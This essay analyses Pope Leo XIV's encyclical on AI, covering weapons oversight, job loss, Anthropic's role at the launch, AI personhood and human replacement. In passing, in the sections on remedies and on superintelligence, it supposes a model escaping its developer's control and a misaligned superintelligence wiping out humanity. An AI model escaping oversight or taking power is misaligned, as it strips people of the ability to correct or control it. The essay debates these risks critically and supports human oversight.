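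The comparison with nuclear disarmament is imperfect, because disarmament means getting rid of the weapons and Leo does not want to get rid of AI. He said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. A closer precedent is the system under which countries run nuclear power stations and let international inspectors check that no fuel goes into bombs. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they would find it much harder to track a finished AI model, which someone can copy in minutes and use for both medicine and military targeting. The large data centres where companies train the most powerful models are easier to find, so an inspection system for AI would probably have to start there.

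In a race, each competitor may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. An appeal to conscience does not remove this problem, so disarming AI in Leo's sense depends on agreements that each side can check.

### Work and unemployment

Leo discusses work and unemployment in nn. 148–156. Winfield and colleagues quote him as saying that higher profits do not justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs", since people are ends and not means. He takes up Francis's complaint about firms that replace workers to cut costs, but adds two qualifications that make it easier to defend. He objects to sacrificing jobs "systematically", so a firm could still close a failing department. He also rules out only profit as a justification, not others such as sparing miners from dust or finding cancers earlier.

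Most real cases are mixed, though. A bank that replaces its call centre with AI may shorten the queue for customers as well as raise its profits, and its managers will cite the shorter queue as the justification. The rule is also hard to follow for a firm whose competitors have already automated, since it may have to choose between cutting some jobs now and losing all of them later. A tax, subsidy or labour law that bound every firm in the industry would protect more jobs than one employer's restraint.

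Olah told the audience at the launch that there is "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale, and that supporting the people displaced would then be a moral imperative of historic proportions. He thought it would be harder still to share the gains with poor countries, since a handful of wealthy nations do most of the development, and he admitted that no mechanism for this exists. Leo agrees that the gains should be shared, and writes that justice today also depends on access to the benefits of innovation, among them medical care and knowledge (n. 161). But Olah was asking how to help people after they lose their jobs, while Leo objects to taking the jobs away for profit. A generous income funded by AI companies' earnings might meet Olah's demand but would not meet Leo's, because in Catholic teaching work gives a person more than pay.

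Leo also applied his concern for the dignity of labour to the Church's own past. Winfield and colleagues report that the encyclical contains the first papal apology for the Holy See's part in legitimising slavery by explicitly authorising European rulers to enslave "infidels".

### Criteria for weapons

Leo sets out the rules on weapons in nn. 197–200. He writes that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal, irreversible decisions to AI, and he wants the chain of command behind every AI-assisted strike to be known, according to Winfield and colleagues. In a later speech he summarised nn. 198–200 as requiring "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

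Each of Leo's adjectives excludes something that armed forces might otherwise call human control. Oversight is not effective if an officer has ten seconds to veto a strike. It is not informed if the screen shows only a score of 87 per cent, and it is not responsible if a dozen people each approved one step and none of them answers for the result. Francis had asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight. Leo's version is easier to apply because an investigator could ask after a strike what the officer knew, whether there was time to stop it and who has to answer for it.

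Winfield and colleagues also report that Leo called the Church's just war theory, which sets conditions for when and how a state may use force, "outdated" given advances in military technology. If Leo meant to discard the theory altogether, he would weaken his own rules, because an overseer has to judge a strike by some standard, and the usual ones, such as sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm, belong to the theory. He may instead mean that governments cite it too easily. Elsewhere in the encyclical, he complains that AI has helped make war seem normal by dulling people to the harm that war causes.

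### Anthropic at the launch

Leo attended the presentation in the Vatican's New Synod Hall and thanked Olah for coming. Olah, who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside AI models, told the audience that every leading AI company, including his own, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial survival, the wish to stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted informed critics outside the companies, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reported that no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument on such a platform before.

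Winfield and colleagues report that some people criticised the invitation as a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic. It could also look like taking sides, because the company was suing the Trump administration at the time. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of it. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with US religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, disagreed with the criticism. He compared Olah's presence to a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises the visitor's importance without endorsing them.

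Boyd's comparison is only partly convincing. Heads of state who visit the pope do not usually help to present his encyclicals, and Boyd went on to credit Anthropic with "genuine goodwill and integrity". Influence over the text would be more serious than the appearance of approval. Vatican officials, who have talked with technology companies for a decade, declined to say who contributed to the encyclical.

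Leo's text is better evidence than the seating plan. He asks for outside regulation of companies like Anthropic, and his objection to a morality determined by a few people applies directly to a firm that chooses its model's character. Olah conceded this when he said that the choice of character belongs more to religion, philosophy and society at large than to computer science. In an opinion piece, Wagman (2026) took the occasion as a sign that Silicon Valley and the Holy See agree, and asked what they know that governments do not. The two agree about the danger, but less clearly about the remedy. Olah asked for critics who will tell the companies when they are failing, while Leo asked for overseers and for laws, which are much harder for a company to ignore.

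### The October meeting and Geneva

The Vatican's new AI commission, which brings together several Vatican departments, held its first meeting after the encyclical. Cardinal Michael Czerny drew attention there to the unprecedented pace of AI's development, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*. On 30 October 2026, commission members met AI researchers at a Vatican event that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organised with the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that the researchers included the physicist Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell warned that the leading developers are trying to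 produce superhuman machines and must change course before it is too late.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered the meeting five considerations, one of which concerns whether machines could be persons. He began by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide and change its applications and, when necessary, to reject them. He said that those who see its development only as a race look at the finish line and forget the people left behind. He then argued that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is a demanding standard given his own account of how developers cultivate these systems, though how many of today's models would meet it depends on what counts as "adequately".

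In the third consideration Leo said that people must never delegate certain decisions. His examples were entries on a list of suspects and in a border-control database, either of which can reduce a person to a piece of data. He then said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human oversight, which is a weaker requirement. If a border officer reviews the software's decisions and corrects the bad ones, there is human oversight, but the agency has still delegated the decisions. The Italian word, *controllo*, can mean either control or checking, so it does not settle which requirement he meant. For killing, Leo clearly intends the stricter rule, since he asked governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. For a database with millions of entries, the weaker rule is probably the only workable one, provided that a traveller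 can reach an official who can correct the record.

The fourth consideration was that AI must serve the common good and not the interests of a privileged few. Leo asked for the benefits to reach those most in need, and for people at different levels of the global community to take part in its development. Last, he said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that "perhaps" the most urgent challenge is the lack of institutions to put them into practice, above all effective international ones. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday, omits the "perhaps". Leo asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for any harm.

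This would give an applicant whom a program rejects without explanation someone to appeal to. It is less suited to harm that nobody can undo. A court can order a company to compensate a patient, but no remedy helps after a weapon has killed the wrong person or a model has escaped its developer's control. Preventing such harm would require an institution with the power to halt a weapons programme or a training run. That institution would need the consent of the governments and companies that are ahead in the race, and they have the least reason to give it.

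States met for talks in Geneva in November. In August the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines pick out human targets on their own. Silverman reports that they urged states to use the Geneva conference to start negotiating a legally binding instrument. The states opened a path towards an agreement but gave nobody a mandate to negotiate the ban that Leo wanted.

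## Leo XIV on whether humanity may be surpassed or replaced

### Four meanings of the question

The laws and institutions that Leo asks for assume that human beings will stay in charge of their machines. In the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he answers people who doubt this or do not want it by saying that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (n. 126). The phrase could refer to machines outperforming people at tasks, taking their jobs, taking over their judgements, or succeeding them as a species.

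Leo largely accepts that machines outperform people. He writes that AI systems often surpass human intelligence "in speed and computational capacity" and bring real benefits (n. 99). He objects to sacrificing jobs for profit and wants a person to answer for each judgement.

In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, John-Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, complicates the point about judgements by distinguishing whether a jury could feel compassion from whether it acquitted an innocent defendant. He argues that a machine without feelings may soon reach compassionate decisions more reliably than the average person, and he wants the Church to explain when human judgement is irreplaceable in itself and when the outcome matters more. The encyclical itself may be an example of this difficulty. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the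 evidence overwhelming that AI wrote large parts of it. If he is right, readers cannot tell from the text which judgements Leo formed himself.

The ban in n. 126 makes most sense as a ban on machines taking humanity's place, since Leo does not object to pocket calculators, which outperform everyone at long division. It is a moral demand, so it leaves open whether machines *could* take that place. People might give it up willingly, because they think something better should follow, or lose it to a system they built and failed to control. Leo argues at length against giving it up but says very little about losing control, and his critics have mostly complained about this omission.

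### The argument of nn. 112–128

Leo starts from Francis's critique of the technocratic paradigm. He thinks AI amplifies this paradigm and so "threatens to normalize an anti-human vision", in which a full life means having more, reducing weakness and controlling everything. In his view, people who measure value by efficiency come to see themselves as "a project to be optimized".

He finds this outlook in some forms of transhumanism, which seeks to enhance people beyond their present limits, and of posthumanism, which denies humans a central place. In a speech at the launch, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, said that some posthumanists even suggest that something should replace humanity (Fernandez 2026). *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, by the scholar Tomer Persico in Persuasion, gives the example of Google co-founder Larry Page, who allegedly called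 Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring a future in which humans survive.

As Levin notes, Leo recognises how varied these views are and does not condemn them wholesale. He objects to the vision behind the technology. If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he writes, they find it easier to accept that some lives are "less useful, less desirable or less worthy". They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable.

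Leo also defends human limits, though he thinks it right to relieve suffering. He writes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them", because someone who has been ill, or has failed, can recognise the dignity of another person in trouble. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said at the launch that limits are part of how people learn compassion, generosity and healthy interdependence.

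He then points to what these limited creatures have achieved, including the abolition of slavery, the Red Cross and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He names Marie Curie and Dorothy Day (n. 124) and praises parents and nurses (n. 125). He allows people to embrace progress that relieves suffering as long as they keep "the capacity for relationship and love" (n. 126). He argues that people do become more than human, but through grace, God's freely given help, rather than machinery (nn. 127–128). He writes that they are saved by "a relationship that liberates, a communion that transforms".

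### Which steps need Christian belief

The warning about less worthy lives is a claim about how people behave, so it does not depend on religious belief, and history gives it some support. In the twentieth century, American states trying to improve the population's heredity sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials judged unfit. But wanting to improve people does not inevitably lead to regarding some lives as less worthy. A parent can vaccinate a child without despising the sick child next door, and a transhumanist can offer enhancement to anyone who wants it while holding that everyone has equal worth.

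In *Where the Pope is right about AI*, David Orban (2026) favours human enhancement but agrees with Leo that people who decline it should keep their dignity. He adds that accepting limits can go too far, as when parents refuse modern medicine for their children. Leo's warning therefore gives good reason to guard against ranking lives, but less reason to oppose enhancement.

An unbeliever can also accept from experience that limits teach compassion, although suffering makes some people bitter instead. Deciding which limits to keep is much harder. Levin contrasts intellectual disability, which many secular people also want society to embrace, with cancer, which the Church wants doctors to cure. He treats medicine that would greatly extend life as an unclear case between the two. A woman who lived to 200 would still fail, grieve and die, so she would presumably still have chances to learn compassion.

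Leo bases the equal worth of all people on God. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026), an editorial in the Jesuit magazine *America*, takes the same view and says that God's action gives humans "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares". The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees that human beings are special but denies that this needs a theological foundation. People give each other names and not numbers, treat a dead body with solemnity and see dementia as a tragedy, not a technical failure. Harcourt thinks these responses come before any theology or ethical theory.

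He explains well why people matter to one another, but his explanation is a weaker argument against a successor to humanity. Someone who shares the view attributed to Page could reply that these responses show only loyalty to one's own kind. People also name chatbots and miss them when a company withdraws them.

The appeal to grace depends entirely on Christian belief, and the word "never" probably does too. Anyone can object to a succession that kills people or that a few impose on the rest. But if everyone freely chose, over several centuries, to have no children and to leave the earth to machines they admired, a secular critic could call this a terrible loss but would find it hard to name a victim. Leo needs his belief that God made humanity for a purpose in order to forbid it absolutely.

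### Experience and understanding

In n. 99 Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He says they have no experiences and no body, feel no joy or pain, have no moral conscience, and "do not understand what they produce". He calls their learning "statistical adaptation" without inner growth.

The claim that AI does not understand already looks doubtful in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December Anthropic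 posted a paper in which an internal model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The models could not have copied these arguments, because nobody had found them before, and a teacher who saw a student do the same would say that the student understood the mathematics.

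Leo uses the word "understand" differently. He writes that AI systems do not understand because they lack "the affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom, a claim that no theorem could refute. Levin thinks Leo is right in this narrow theological sense, but expects most readers to take the word more broadly. They may conclude that AI cannot do dangerous things that would require deep understanding in a human.

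Leo's denial could also rest on other grounds. Arab News' *AI is no match for the marvels of humanity* contrasts AI tools, which find patterns in enormous quantities of data, with people, who form theories from a few examples. This is a difference in how each learns, and it is little evidence of what either can do afterwards. Leo could also use a better-known argument, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following a rule book. He concluded that handling symbols correctly is not the same as understanding them. Philosophers still dispute this, but even if Searle was right, the man's answers are correct, so the argument sets no limit on what a machine can achieve.

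An AI system's ability to solve a hard problem is no evidence that it has experiences. But it is fair to ask how Leo knows that it has none, since one paragraph earlier he writes that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how these systems work (n. 98). Häggström sees some tension here, though not quite a contradiction. He objects to the inference that a system made of simple parts cannot be intelligent, since the brain is made of atoms. He allows that Leo, unlike a secular sceptic, can coherently reply that human beings also have immortal souls. On that view, Leo's denial rests on his beliefs about people, not on inspecting a model, so n. 98 does not undermine it, but it will not persuade anyone who does not believe in souls.

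Levin reads n. 99 as a statement about present systems that leaves open whether future ones might suffer. Leo's present tense allows this reading, but Orban quotes a less cautious line, "no computational system, however sophisticated, can create a heart that gives itself", which also applies to future machines, at least in what it says about love.

Leo holds that human dignity comes from God and not from ability. Persico explains that this has become urgent because, if dignity came from intelligence, a more intelligent machine would have a stronger claim to it. On Leo's account, neither a mathematician whom Claude has outdone nor a baby who cannot count has any less dignity. If a model turned out to feel pain, Leo would have to reconsider how people may treat it, but human dignity would not be diminished. The Church already holds that animals have a value of their own without human dignity,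 and it could say something similar about machines.

### Rights and legal personhood

Leo XIV returned to n. 99 in his October 2026 address, where he told researchers that machines are tools, not persons. He said that giving AI systems rights, or even legal personality, risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who are harmed to face "a faceless entity".

A strong argument against legal personhood for software is that companies could use it to avoid liability. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and face lawsuits. Suppose a lender could register its loan software as a separate legal person with no money. An applicant whom the software had unlawfully rejected might win in court and collect nothing, while the lender kept its profits.

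Rights for AI do not have to reduce human liability. Laws against cruelty protect a horse without making it a legal person or excusing its owner when it kicks someone. A similar rule for AI would leave developers fully liable, so Leo's argument about responsibility does not show that it is impossible to wrong a model. He relies on n. 99 for that claim, where he says that AI systems feel no pain.

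Anthropic is less sure, and has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban applies only in extreme cases, and not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Häggström thinks that Olah, in an otherwise very polite speech at the launch of the encyclical, also hinted that n. 99 is wrong.

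Anthropic's ban gives its models no legal rights, so Leo could accept it as a precaution and still oppose AI personhood. He has some reason to be wary, because the company sells these models and customers may find one with an inner life more appealing. But Anthropic treats the question of whether they have an inner life as unsettled, and Leo does not say what evidence would change his mind.

### The missing superintelligence

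Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), complains that Leo never discusses AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see in it, and doesn't engage with the fact that AI companies see themselves as developing a new species and not just tools. Hashim thinks that parts of the encyclical read like an AI ethics paper from 2022, and that retraining, one of Leo's answers to job losses, suits only small-scale unemployment. The omission of AGI also surprised Levin, because *Antiqua et nova* had mentioned it a year earlier. He wants another encyclical, preferably before AGI arrives.

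Häggström makes the most serious charge, that the text never discusses the risk that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He thinks this omission implies that the risk is too remote to deserve attention. He traces the omission to n. 99, since someone who denies that machines are really intelligent may easily assume that they can never challenge humanity's position.

This explanation is plausible, but *Antiqua et nova* also denies that AI can think, and it still discusses AGI and existential risk. Leo himself says that nobody fully understands these systems (n. 98), that they often outpace people and that they have no conscience (n. 99). A very powerful system of that kind is close to what alignment researchers fear. Harcourt calls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined robot, which destroys humanity to make paperclips, "super stupid" because it cannot judge what is worth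 doing. He may be right, but the robot would be just as dangerous.

Leo's defenders give several reasons for his silence. Francis Clooney, a Jesuit professor at Harvard, observes in Clooney and Zegarra (2026) that Leo says little about AI because definitions date quickly, and that he refers readers to *Antiqua et nova*. The philosopher Philip Larrey told Angelus News that the encyclical is mainly about the Church's social doctrine. In *A.I. and the human person*, the Jesuit moral theologian Thomas Massaro (2026) credits Leo with "measured judgments" about the technology's promises and risks. Schneider (2026) argues in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* that Leo set out to counter the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture.

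These are good reasons for a pope to avoid forecasts. But if nobody knows how fast AI will develop, that is also a reason to prepare for the worst outcomes. The reference to *Antiqua et nova* helps only a little, because that document mostly reports other people's opinions about AGI. If Schneider is right, Leo still needed to say which parts of the apocalyptic story are false.

Leo has better replies of his own. His call for slower adoption (n. 106) and his remark that developers cultivate AI more than they build it (n. 98) would both apply most strongly to the most powerful systems. Spadaro (2026), in *Magnifica e ferita*, concludes from the second point that a sower is responsible for what he sows even when he does not control what grows. In October Leo came closer to the critics' concern by preferring reliable systems to powerful ones that nobody can adequately predict or control. A company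 that adopted this preference as a rule could not release a superintelligence that it did not know how to control.

Leo has not said what anyone should do if a company builds a superintelligence anyway, or what should happen if one proves safe and does everything better than people. Hashim quotes the writer Dean Ball, who asks what humans should do as they are "eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet". It follows from nn. 112–128 that people can go on caring for one another, because their worth never came from their intelligence. That is part of an answer, but it does not settle who should govern, or whether people should follow the machine's advice when it is nearly always right.

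### Remaining human or becoming something more

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, thinks Leo's aim is too small. Writing in the National Catholic Reporter, she objects to his statement that people's duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". To her, "remain" suggests that human nature is already complete and only needs protection.

Delio prefers "become", an idea she takes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and ultimately towards Christ. He expected human minds to join in a "noosphere", a sphere of collective thought. She contrasts transhumanists, who want to use technology to escape the individual body, with Teilhard's "ultrahumanism", in which technology helps humanity grow into a richer shared consciousness.

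Delio also uses Leo's own account of the person against him. He holds that people are made for relationship, so she argues that a vast new web of relations involving machines could be the next medium of personhood rather than its end. In her view, Leo notices that people go to AI for advice and even love, but he cannot explain why. Drawing on the psychologist Carl Jung, she argues that Christians learned to look for God entirely outside themselves and now project what they have lost onto the machine.

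She grants that Leo is right about limits, which she too regards as a medium of love. She also says Teilhard saw that, without love, the convergence of minds he envisioned could end in totalitarian rule.

The best reply to Delio is in nn. 127–128, where Leo expects grace to transform people. The two disagree about whether technology has a part in that transformation, and Delio's position is harder to defend. Biologists have not found that evolution aims at love, so her view depends on faith as much as his does. If the same network could produce either communion or tyranny, people also need a way to tell which they are building. Delio's test is whether the network leads to greater love, which is close to the condition Leo sets in n. 126.

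That condition allows more change than the word "remain" suggests. If the essence of humanity is the capacity for relationship and love, a woman with an implant that doubled her memory would still be fully human, and so might descendants who looked and thought very differently from people today. Leo does not say how much they could change before he would consider humanity replaced.
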